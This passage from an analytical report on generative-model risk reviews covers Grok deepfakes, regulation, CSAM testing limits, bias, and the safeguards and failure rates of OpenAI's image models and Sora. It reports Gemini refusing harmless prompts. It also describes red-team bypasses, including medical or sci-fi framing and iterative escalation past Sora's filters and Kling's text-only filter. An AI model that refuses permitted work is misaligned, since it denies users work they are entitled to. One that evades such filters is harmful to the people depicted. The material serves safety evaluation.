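Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in X's three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that X should have covered it, though X might argue that Grok is a different company's product. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right, because Grok posts pictures in X's own threads. If a platform can leave out newly added functions, its risk report will omit those that most need a review.

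Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had less power over the model. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, Ofcom said its investigation could not include xAI because the law limits its powers over images from a standalone chatbot, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed the risk of deepfakes spreading on its network, but not whether xAI should have released the editor.

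Ofcom then announced that its staff would test Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. Nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had still not ruled on X's duties, whereas Grok's users had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

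### Laws on sexual images made without consent

Most early laws applied to people who shared images. In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent became a crime in January 2024. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish one, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither law covered making such an image without sharing it. Britain added an offence of creating or requesting one, which took effect in early 2026, after the outcry over Grok.

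These laws don't cover everything Grok's users made. The American act applies to nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini would probably fall outside it, even if the user made it to humiliate her. A developer that blocks only illegal pictures will therefore allow many that a reasonable person would object to.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the tools. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems whose purpose is to create sexual images without consent or child abuse material, as well as systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this. The second part matters more for general-purpose image generators, since hardly any large developer would advertise its product for creating such images.

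Kitson (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that reasonable measures could include safe prompt design and abuse detection. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that people can comment on them until 8 January 2027. Developers therefore have to comply before the guidance is final. Published weights will be an especially hard case, because it is unclear whether a filter that any user can delete counts as a reasonable measure.

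The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps off their platforms, according to Benton (2026) in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not fully enforced the Digital Services Act. But that act mainly places duties on platforms and other online services, while the new ban applies directly to AI systems, including those sold as separate apps.

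### Testing for material that is illegal to make

A red team can check whether an image generator produces gore by asking for it and looking at the results, but it cannot safely test for child sexual abuse material this way, because a tester who got past the safeguards would be committing a crime. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that possessing or creating this material is illegal in the United States, so red teaming a model with it is also illegal, even if the material is simulated.

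Developers can still gather indirect evidence in several ways:

- They can test the filter on written requests without running the image generator. This shows how many requests the filter would stop, but not what the model would draw if one got through.
- They can test separately whether the model draws naked adults and whether it draws realistic children. A model that can do both can probably combine them, so a developer may decide to remove one of the abilities.
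- They can have a model edit photographs of consenting adults, to see whether it will undress people at all.
- They can compare training data and uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and use a classifier to look for new ones.

OpenAI does the last of these with fingerprints from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a child protection organisation that also supplies a classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counts fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new abuse material, and notes that the data needed to build one is illegal to possess. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check the accuracy of a supplier's classifier. OpenAI has since published a model card for a classifier of its own.

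In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised testers legally check whether a model can produce child abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The IWF, which supported the change, had confirmed 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

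Authorised testing would let a developer measure a failure rate before release instead of inferring it. But somebody has to produce and look at the images, so the permission needs strict rules on who does the work, how they store the results and when they destroy them. The permission also wouldn't help an American company testing in California. OpenAI supports a New York bill that would give legal protection to companies working to detect and reduce such material.

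### Bias in pictures of people

Some faults in image generators come from their safeguards. When OpenAI removed sexual pictures from DALL·E 2's training data, it also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, compared with 6% for "man", and a model trained on the filtered data generated fewer images of women. OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training.

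DALL·E 2's output was still unbalanced after that repair, so OpenAI added another in July 2022. When a prompt described a person without mentioning race or gender, the system then produced a wider range of people. In OpenAI's evaluation, users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Some users guessed that the system was secretly adding words to their prompts. They asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, and the sign sometimes read "black" or "female".

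Stable Diffusion had no such correction. In 2023, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg used it to make more than 5,000 pictures of people in 14 jobs and three categories linked to crime. About 3% of the pictured judges were women, compared with 34% of American judges. About 70% of the pictured fast-food workers had darker skin, although 70% of American fast-food workers were white. The model thus exaggerated the gender gap among judges and reversed the racial makeup of fast-food workers.

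A reviewer still has to choose a standard to compare the pictures with. A model that matched the American workforce would draw roughly two in three judges as men, but a schoolbook publisher might reasonably want equal numbers of men and women. Measurement cannot settle that choice, so a developer should state which standard it used.

On 1 February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, after tuning the system to show a range of people. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got some who were Black or Asian, and pictures of America's founding fathers were similarly inaccurate. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

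The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts entirely. The tuning suited a request for "a nurse", which leaves race open, but not a request for a soldier in the German army of 1943, where the historical setting mostly determines race.

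A test that measured only how varied the people were would have scored the historical pictures as a success. Reviewers would also have needed prompts for which more variety made the answer worse, to catch the fault, and harmless requests, to count refusals. Most safeguards need similarly broad tests, because a developer that tests a correction only on the problem it was meant to solve will miss its other effects.

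Because Google hosted the model, it was able to stop it from generating pictures of people for all users within three weeks of launch. Google began restoring the feature six months later, in August 2024, starting with paying users. It still excluded realistic pictures of identifiable individuals and all pictures of minors.

### How current models treat real people

Both companies have since relaxed their rules. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, released in 2023, refused requests that named a public figure. In March 2025, OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures, subject to its rules on sexual, violent and hateful content. It also let people opt out of being depicted.

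Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang did not want OpenAI to decide who was important enough to deserve protection, and preferred to prevent specific harms rather than refuse whole subjects. OpenAI stayed more cautious about anyone under 18. Jang also wrote that changing a policy after feedback "isn't failure". That is reasonable for a rule about satire, which OpenAI can soon tighten again, but less so for sexual images of real people, who will already have been harmed by the time OpenAI receives the feedback.

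An opt-out list is a good solution for politicians, who know that strangers want to make images of them, but it does little for private people, who may learn about the tool only after someone has used it to depict them. A reader commenting on the essay asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" people.

Google has moved in the same direction. In August 2025, a year after excluding identifiable people, it promoted a Gemini image editor for its ability to preserve a person's likeness in photographs of users and their friends and family. Google offered developers using Imagen through its API three settings: no people, adults only, or people of all ages. Adults only was the default, and the all-ages setting was not available in the EU or the UK. Restricting images of children is a blunt rule, since it also stops a publisher from illustrating a children's book with realistic pictures of them, but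 it doesn't require guessing what a user wants.

OpenAI publishes test results for its image models. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, it wrote prompts meant to produce prohibited pictures and counted how often such a picture would have reached the user. It compared two versions, Sunburst and the faster Flare, with the older Images 2.0.

| Kind of picture | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
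| All categories | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Other, including compromising pictures of real people | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

The newer models appear to block more prohibited pictures, but the differences are small, and OpenAI states that none of those in this table is statistically significant. The percentages for sexual pictures are consistent with a set of 193 prompts in which the safeguards missed four prohibited pictures from Images 2.0, one from Sunburst and two from Flare. The result also depends on the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, reports that Images 2.0 let through 27 prohibited pictures in 3,112 attempts, or 0.87%, about half the rate in September.

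The April results better show how the layers of protection work together. The model produced 685 prohibited pictures. The check on finished images caught 598 of them, and the check on prompts caught another 60. In a second mode, where the model reasons before drawing, it produced far fewer prohibited pictures, but the checks caught a smaller share, so the final failure rate was almost the same.

The September card has no separate figure for minors or for undressing real people. OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors, and the law limits what those can include. OpenAI has less reason to withhold a figure for adults. It could photograph 100 consenting volunteers, try to get the model to undress them in the photos, and publish how often the attempts succeeded.

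Besides likeness, OpenAI's image reviews cover biological risk. In April, a bioweapons expert found a few diagrams from Images 2.0 accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous. OpenAI responded by adapting its biological safety policy to images. For Images 2.5, OpenAI had the model write its reasoning and answers inside a picture so that the company could reuse tests designed for language models. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, but the company kept the extra protection.

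Even a low failure rate can mean many victims when image generators are used this widely. OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models, according to The Next Web. If one request in 10,000 asked for a sexual picture of a real person, and the safeguards failed on 0.52% of those, the models would produce about 1,560 such pictures a week.

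## Video generators

A video generator can cause the same harms as an image generator, because every frame of a video is a picture. Motion and sound add risks and make the checks harder to design. OpenAI's Sora is the best-documented case, because over two years the company released it in several stages and changed its rules on depicting real people.

### What motion and sound add

A fake video can provide false evidence of an event. It can show a politician accepting a suitcase of cash, counting the money and hiding it, whereas a fake photograph might show only the politician standing next to the suitcase.

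When a generated video includes sound, viewers can see a person speak in a matching voice. A cloned voice on the phone comes without a face. But Sora made finished clips, which can't respond to a relative's questions, so they are better suited to faking a confession or a celebrity endorsement than an emergency call.

Some harm appears only when picture, sound and movement are combined. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Sora rules after offensive Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes surfaced* describes a Sora clip of King making monkey noises at a lectern. A single frame might have looked like an ordinary speech, and a transcript might have contained no offensive words.

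Checking a sample of frames has a similar weakness, because a video can be harmful even if each frame may look innocent. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the first public version's child safety classifiers examined two frames per second of finished video, and its check for deceptive election content examined one. A 20-second video at 30 frames per second has 600 frames, so these checks would cover 40 and 20 of them. That is enough to catch nudity that lasts several seconds, but much less useful against a fake video of someone taking a bribe.

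Some videos become harmful only after they leave the app. In OpenAI's example, a filmmaker could use a protest scene in a drama, while somebody else could post it as news. The company considered it neither practical nor advisable to prevent every such misuse. Instead, it put provenance marks on its videos. These help only if they stay on the video and viewers look for them.

### Sora in 2024

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024. It gave access to red teamers and to some artists, designers and filmmakers, according to *Skapa video från text*, the Swedish version of its original Sora page. The public could only watch samples, so the announcement served as publicity as well as the first stage of release.

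Over nine months, more than 300 artists and other early users in over 60 countries sent the model more than 500,000 requests. Some told OpenAI that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, and the company decided to loosen this safeguard by letting paying customers download videos without it. The feedback was useful for understanding professional work, but it came from people with no wish to deceive anyone.

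Red teamers in nine countries tested Sora for misuse between September and December 2024, covering more than 15,000 generated videos and other outputs. Others had tested a version without the product's safeguards earlier in the year. The later group found that a medical or science fiction setting made it easier to get sexual content past the filters. They also picked the most worrying video that Sora would make and used it as the starting material for the next one. This method, which a test made up of separate prompts would have missed, eventually produced prohibited content that no single prompt could.

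OpenAI added safeguards in response and released Sora on 9 December to paying ChatGPT users aged 18 or over. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) explains that only a small pilot group could upload pictures or videos of people. Artists valued this feature, but OpenAI wanted to see how the group used it before offering it to others. Nobody in the pilot could upload pictures of children.

The system card reports how well several of the filters worked:

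- **Nudity and suggestive content.** In a test with about 200 prohibited samples, the checks on requests blocked 97.25%. Adding the checks on finished videos raised this to 97.59%, a difference of about one sample.
- **Deceptive election content.** The filter caught 98.23% of prohibited material in a test of about 500 artificial prompts. About one in nine of the items it flagged was harmless.
- **Children.** A classifier missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children, or about 2%. It also mistook 323 of 1,050 cartoons and other unrealistic pictures of children for real ones.

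The nudity result suggests that the second layer of protection added very little, perhaps because it missed whatever the first had missed. The mistakes about cartoons are more acceptable, since a user who can't animate a drawing is harmed much less than a child whose photograph somebody sexualises.

### Sora 2 and its tests

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, which added speech and sound effects, and a social app where people could share their videos and alter each other's. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) states that the company set stricter rules for video than for images because of the added realism, motion and sound.

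| Date | Who could use Sora | Rules on real people |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Red teamers and selected artists | Testing and feedback only |
| December 2024 | Paying ChatGPT users aged 18 or over, outside much of Europe | Uploads of people for a small pilot group |
| September 2025 | Invited users in the United States and Canada, including teenagers | Users could lend their own likeness; no photographs of people |
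| March 2026 | App users | Photographs of other people, if the user declared that they had agreed |

OpenAI again used outside red teamers for Sora 2. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions "thousands of adversarial prompts" but not how many testers took part, so readers cannot compare the effort with the previous year's 15,000 outputs. OpenAI ran the prompts through a version of the model trained to comply with every request, then measured how many of the resulting videos its filters blocked.

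| Kind of content | Prohibited videos that got through | Harmless videos blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The filters were better at stopping sexual videos of real people than other sexual videos, which is a sensible priority because the former have a victim. But nearly one in 20 violent videos got through. The card also has no figure for non-sexual, non-political videos that use a real person's likeness, such as one showing them committing a theft. Such videos caused much of the trouble after the launch.

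### How people lent Sora their likeness

OpenAI did not let users upload photographs of people to Sora 2 at launch. Instead, it built a feature that let users put themselves and consenting friends into videos. It first called these likenesses "cameos" and later "characters". The feature worked like this:

1. The user recorded a short video in the app, showing their face from several angles and speaking.
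2. During the recording, the user followed a series of instructions meant to prevent impersonation, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports.
3. OpenAI used the recording to verify the user's identity and to capture their appearance and voice.
4. The user chose who else could put them in videos.
5. The app notified the user when somebody did, and let them see every such video, including unpublished drafts.
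6. The user could remove a video or withdraw permission at any time.

This was stronger than a spoken-consent check for voice cloning because Sora users kept some control after the recording and could look at a friend's draft and delete it. An actor who reads out a consent sentence may never hear what the customer does with the clone.

The main weakness of Sora's consent system was that users agreed to the use of their likeness before they knew what videos would be made. A woman might let a friend use her likeness for a holiday joke and then find a video that showed her drunk at a fictional wedding. She could remove the video from Sora, but not a copy the friend had already downloaded. OpenAI later added an optional setting that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to a person's appearance.

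### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

The consent feature did not protect dead people, who could not use it. Within three weeks of the launch, fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop and fleeing the police had spread across social media, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Users also made videos of Princess Diana, Malcolm X and Robin Williams, whose daughter publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of him.

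According to its system card, Sora 2 would block videos of real people, except users who had consented. The card mentions no exception for the dead, but OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures. After Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complained, the company blocked videos of him and said that estates and other authorised representatives could ask it to block a person's likeness. It also said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures.

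That argument has some merit. A teacher might want to show a historical speech that nobody filmed, and a family with full control could block fair criticism of a dead politician. But a rule that works on request mostly protects people with organised estates. The daughter of an unknown man might not learn about a video of him until thousands of people had seen it. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, from the University of Miami's law review, questions whether acting first and apologising later serves society's interests.

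OpenAI already required living people to opt in before Sora could reproduce their voice or likeness, but the app sometimes generated the actor Bryan Cranston's anyway, according to Investing.com's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2* (2025). Unlike the King videos, which exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules, these videos showed that its filters did not always enforce existing rules.

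Cranston raised concerns about Sora 2 with his union, SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI expressed regret, strengthened its filters and agreed to work with the union and the main talent agencies on further protections, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports. A teacher whose pupils put her in a fake video has no comparable organisation to negotiate for her.

Both problems came to light while Sora 2 was still invitation-only, and OpenAI responded within weeks. This is some evidence that staging a video release can reveal faults while the developer can still fix them. However, the invitations limited who could make videos but not who could watch them. Even a small first stage can therefore do a lot of harm, because one invited user can make a clip that millions of people see.

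Even in its invitation-only first stage, the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. The invitations also had a commercial purpose. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted people to join with their friends, which is a reasonable way to start a social network but does not select for careful users. By late October, people in several countries could join without an invitation for a limited time.

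### Photographs of other people

OpenAI later relaxed the rule against uploading photographs of people. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) describes letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends. Users first had to attest that they had the right to upload the picture and that the people in it had consented.

This was much weaker consent than the recording. A cameo required the person whose likeness Sora copied to take part, but for a photograph OpenAI relied on the word of the person who wanted the video, much as several voice-cloning companies rely on a ticked box. The person in the photograph might not have a Sora account, and OpenAI does not describe any way for them to learn about the video or delete it.

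OpenAI tried to compensate by limiting what users could make in these videos more strictly than in cameos. The limits were stricter still for pictures of children and young-looking people. OpenAI also watermarked every such video that a user shared.

There is a good case for this trade. A grandfather who wants to animate an old family photograph could not reasonably ask each of the 12 people in it to record a video. If the filters reliably allow only a wave or a smile, weak proof of consent does little harm. The Cranston videos give reason to doubt that the filters were that reliable. Even a gentle video can upset someone who never agreed to it, such as a woman whose former partner animates a picture of her.

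The day after that post, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It has not published results showing how often people uploaded photographs without consent.

### Why Sora closed

OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, with the API due to follow in September. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown*, the company wanted the computing power that Sora used for coding tools and business customers instead.

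The closure therefore does not show whether Sora's safeguards worked, because a video app can be too expensive to run with or without abuse by its users.

Closing the app also didn't undo its effects. A critic quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* argued that Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure whether videos in their feeds were real, including footage of conflict in Iran. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because Sora was one of several generators making realistic videos at the time.

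### Veo and Kling

Google's Veo 3 could generate sound in May 2025, four months before Sora 2 (Willison, 2025). That July, Google let paying Gemini users turn a photograph into an eight-second video with sound, without requiring recorded consent from the people pictured. Google thus started with roughly the kind of access that OpenAI introduced last, and relied on filters, usage rules and watermarks to limit harm.

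Google was more cautious the following year, when it held back speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash. It is hard to say whether Google or OpenAI protected people better, because each company tested its own model with its own prompts. An outside group could compare the two models better by trying the same 1,000 requests on both.

Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, is also a hosted model. In July 2024, TechCrunch reported that Kling rejected prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, including prompts that named President Xi Jinping. But it would animate a portrait of Xi if the accompanying text did not name him. The filter apparently checked the text but not the image. Kuaishou has since released newer versions, so the test is better evidence of a common design fault than of Kling's current behavior.

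### How people use open-weight video models

None of these companies published the weights of the models described above. Other developers have published theirs, and a user with a private copy can ignore consent checks and switch off filters. The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, first published in December 2025 and later updated, Max Kamachee, Stephen Casper and colleagues investigated which models people use to make sexual videos. They began with general-purpose video models released since the start of 2024 and kept those that people had downloaded from Hugging Face over 10,000 times in the previous month, which gave them ten model families.

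They then counted search results for each family on Civitai, a site where people share altered models and the pictures and videos they make, and on six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content. They also used an archive of models from Civitai. They divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means the family comes up disproportionately often in sexual material.

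| Model | Reddit searches | Altered models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x, from Alibaba | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, from Stability AI | 1.90 | 0.89 | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo, from Tencent | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video, from Lightricks | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

On Reddit, Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together made up 86% of the sexual results and 40% of the ordinary ones. The researchers also list HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately sexual, but the evidence for those two is mixed because each exceeds 1 on only one of the three measures. Wan is the only model above 1 on all three, but on Civitai it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the ordinary ones, so its role there mostly reflects its general popularity.

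Search results are an indirect measure of abuse because they count all sexual content, including videos of invented people. The researchers had to assume that the same models are popular for nonconsensual videos of real people. The study also covers mainly English-language sites. It is better evidence of which models people prefer for sexual videos than of how many people have been victimized with each model.

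For comparison, the researchers ran the Reddit searches for Grok Imagine, a hosted xAI model that deliberately allows sexual videos, and found a ratio of 0.58. They collected that figure in November 2025, a month before users began using Grok to digitally undress women in photographs on X. They acknowledge that hosted models can also be badly abused when their safeguards are weak.

### What the developers reported

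The researchers also read the technical reports for all ten families and looked for five safeguards against sexual images made without consent. They asked the developers for more information and received one brief reply, about CogVideoX.

| Safeguard | Families with any mention | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sexual material from the training data | 2 | One sentence for Wan; CogVideoX only in the email |
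| Further training to suppress the ability or make it hard to restore | 0 | |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 2 | Red teaming for Nvidia's Cosmos; CogVideoX only in the email |
| Staged deployment | 0 | |
| A licence that forbids such images | 5 | Between one sentence and two sections |

So the most common safeguard was a licence term, which is also the hardest to enforce against someone using a private copy. None of the developers reported testing a model after training it further on sexual material, even though people who abuse open models often use versions altered in this way. Some developers may have taken precautions that they did not report, or that they reported in another language, but outsiders then cannot tell which precautions work.

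Alibaba wrote in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from all of Wan's training data, yet Wan became one of the most popular models for making sexual videos. Either the filter let too much through or users restored the model's ability to make them with further training. Alibaba did not publish enough detail to tell which.

### Proposals for developers and model-sharing sites

The researchers propose that developers filter their training data more thoroughly, use further training to suppress the model's ability to generate sexual content, and test how easily someone can restore that ability. They also recommend that developers offer the model as a hosted service before publishing its weights.

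Their evidence for filtering comes from image models. On Civitai they found 37,075 altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x tagged as sexual, but only 186 of Stable Diffusion 2.x, whose developers had removed most sexual pictures from the training data. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people made far fewer altered versions of 2.x for any purpose. The ratio of sexual to ordinary versions is a fairer measure. It still fell sharply, from 0.49 to 0.20, but rose to 0.69 for the next model, SDXL.

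Methods for suppressing an ability after training are less mature, and users can partly undo most of them with clever prompts or a little further training. One newer method withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while leaving the model able to learn from harmless ones. Most of this research has used image models, though the researchers expect the same techniques to work for video.

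Sites that share models could remove versions designed for abuse. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

The researchers argue that a developer's precautions are still worthwhile even though anyone can use Wan instead, because the extra effort deters casual users, and many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find free copies.

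The piracy comparison suggests that a small obstacle can change what many people do, but it won't stop a stalker who has chosen a victim and will spend a weekend learning to use Wan. The developer also has to be able to afford the obstacle. The researchers note that staged deployment is harder for academics and small companies, which may be unable to pay for a hosted trial. Such a group could still filter its training data, then train a private copy of the model on pictures of consenting adults to test how quickly the missing ability returns.

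## What carries over from one kind of model to another

A company that has reviewed a chatbot already has a committee, a team of testers and a way to handle complaints. If it then builds a video generator, it can save a lot of time by reusing them, provided they still catch the harms that matter.

### The case for reuse, and a reply

Weidinger and colleagues argue from Google DeepMind's experience that similar methods, lessons and institutions apply to the whole range of harms, from bias and child safety to help with biological weapons. Different research communities tend to study these harms, but testing for them takes much the same work. Researchers always have to choose a measure, check that it captures the harm, keep the test prompts out of the training data, and explain the results to whoever decides on the release. A company with a separate team for each harm would have to solve these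 problems several times.

Google DeepMind has also applied lessons from one kind of model to another. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues called AlphaFold more complex than most of the company's projects, but wrote that they were using some of what they had learned from it in other releases. For example, the company wanted a wider range of outside advice at every stage.

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that only the procedure transfers. A committee may be very good at reading failure rates, but it won't learn from reviewing chatbots that some banks identify customers by voice, so somebody has to bring in that knowledge from outside.

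Weidinger and colleagues give some evidence that tests may not carry over from one kind of model to another. Many existing tests cover only text, they note, and models that handle pictures or sound need new ones because harm takes different forms there. One such test gives a model a photograph of a person and the question, "What level of education does this person have?" A photograph usually doesn't show that, so a confident reply suggests that the model is relying on a stereotype, a fault that a text-only test would miss. Even a good text test may not work in translation, because many harms are specific to a culture.

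### Testing the claim part by part

The table rates how well each part of a review designed for a text chatbot carries over to other kinds of model. "Unchanged" means reviewers can use the part as it is, "new content" means the procedure works but needs different knowledge, and "fails" means the part gives a misleading answer or none.

| Part of the review | Science | Speech | Images | Video | A case |
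|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing harms | New content | New content | New content | New content | Video can exaggerate a gesture into a stereotype, which a list for still pictures would miss |
| Outside experts | New content | New content | New content | New content | AlphaFold's reviewers needed biosecurity specialists, who may know little about phone fraud |
| Comparison with existing tools | Unchanged | New content for fraud; fails for likenesses | Fails for likenesses | Fails for likenesses | Grok's users wronged each woman anew, although "undressing" websites already existed |
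| Tests | Fails for the worst harms | New content | New content; fails for child abuse material | New content; fails for child abuse material | Nobody can safely make a dangerous protein to see whether it works |
| Access limits | New content | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | OpenAI gave Voice Engine to a few partners first, as it had done with GPT-2 |
| Safeguards | New content | New content | New content | New content | The spoken consent sentence for a cloned voice has no equivalent for a photograph |
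| Monitoring | Fails | Fails for phone calls | Unchanged for public posts | Unchanged for public posts | Outsiders could count the pictures Grok posted, but nobody can count calls in cloned voices |

A reviewer could dispute several of these judgements, but the sceptic seems mostly right. Access limits transfer best, because an account system works the same way whatever the model produces. Even these limits need adapting for science, where the developer may have to check whether an applicant can handle the resulting material safely. They also fail for any model once its weights are public.

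Most chatbot review procedures also work for other generative models, but several of those that fail concern the most serious harms, such as a dangerous molecule or sexual images of a child. A company that copies its chatbot review may therefore produce a complete set of documents that covers the worst outcomes badly.

A list of harms is easier to reuse when it is written as a checklist. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue of risks for general-purpose models partly to serve as one, because engineers overlook fewer risks when they go through a list, but they warn against treating it as exhaustive. A team with a new kind of model should start from such a list and then ask people who know the subject what is missing.

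### Why some parts fail

Models differ in how much work someone who wants to misuse a model has to do after getting the output. A protein design still has to be made in a laboratory, while a fake picture is ready to send. A reviewer of a biological design tool therefore learns a lot by asking laboratory scientists what would stop an attacker. For an image generator, the share of prohibited pictures that reach users is a fairly direct measure of harm.

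Harms also differ in how often they happen and how many people each one hurts, which affects how much a test can prove. If testers try a model n times and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. (A model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.)

A reviewer checking for violent pictures might accept the uncertainty that remains after 1,000 tests without a failure. If the harm could kill thousands of people, the reviewer might want a failure rate below one in a million, and showing that would take about three million such tests. This is one reason reviewers of severe risks check whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, while reviewers of image generators count failures.

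When a chatbot gives bad advice, the person harmed is often the user, who can complain to the developer. The victim of a fake video may never have used the app that made it, so complaint forms and user surveys will miss her unless the developer also takes reports from people without accounts. She can at least give or refuse consent to the use of her face, but consent checks are useless against biological harm because no one can consent on behalf of everyone a virus might infect.

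A developer can learn from an early stage of release only if the harm shows up before the next stage begins. People may notice a fake picture on a social network within hours. A scam victim may discover the loss days later and never learn that the caller's voice was cloned. Years could pass between a protein design and an attack, and investigators might not be able to tell which model the attacker used.

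Some harms are also limited by safeguards that do not depend on the developer, such as DNA-order screening. Banks can add their own by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity. A woman shown in a sexual deepfake has much less outside protection, because a website can usually remove the picture only after somebody has seen it.

These differences depend more on the harm than on the kind of model. OpenAI could reuse its language-model tests for biological risk on ChatGPT Images 2.5 because the danger was the same in both cases, that the model would give a novice useful instructions. This supports the claim by Weidinger and colleagues, which is about methods for assessing harms. It gives little support for using a chatbot test to find out whether a video generator will misuse someone's face.

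### Where tests are missing

The first review of a new kind of model is likely to be the weakest, because the developer has no customers to learn from yet. Weidinger and colleagues recommend making tests realistic by basing prompts on how customers already use a product, where its privacy policy allows this. The developer of a new kind of product can recruit people to try the model instead, but they may not behave as the public will.

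Testers also tend to check one action at a time. *PREEMPT* (2026) reports that researchers mostly test image protections, including watermarks, against a single edit, and that repeated editing remains "largely unexplored". Real users edit a picture, look at the result and edit it again. Sora's red teamers reached prohibited content in a similar way.

The law limits some tests, and the limits vary from place to place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, allows red teaming to check compliance with the ban. But this exception depends on a defence in national law, so a test that is legal in one member state may be a crime in another. A company with testers in several countries may have to move the work or skip the test.

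### One speech model in four products

Application risk is risk that depends on how a model is used or what product it is part of, not just on the model itself. Gipiškis and colleagues make a related distinction between a model and a system that contains it. For example, ChatGPT began as a language model combined with a content filter. The same model without the filter would have been a different system with different risks.

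Consider a speech model that can imitate any voice from a short sample. One company builds four products with it.

| Product | Who chooses the voice | Who hears it | What the review must ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset reading voice | The developer | The user | Did the actor agree to this use? Does the voice read names, numbers and less common languages correctly? |
| A patient's restored voice | The patient, perhaps with a doctor's help | Family, friends and strangers | How can she consent if she can't speak? Who else can type words for her voice to say? |
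| Phone agent | The business that makes the calls | Whoever answers | Does the listener know that it is a machine, and whom it works for? |
| Cloning service | Any customer | Anyone | Did the speaker agree, and to what? Can the company trace the customer and switch the voice off? |

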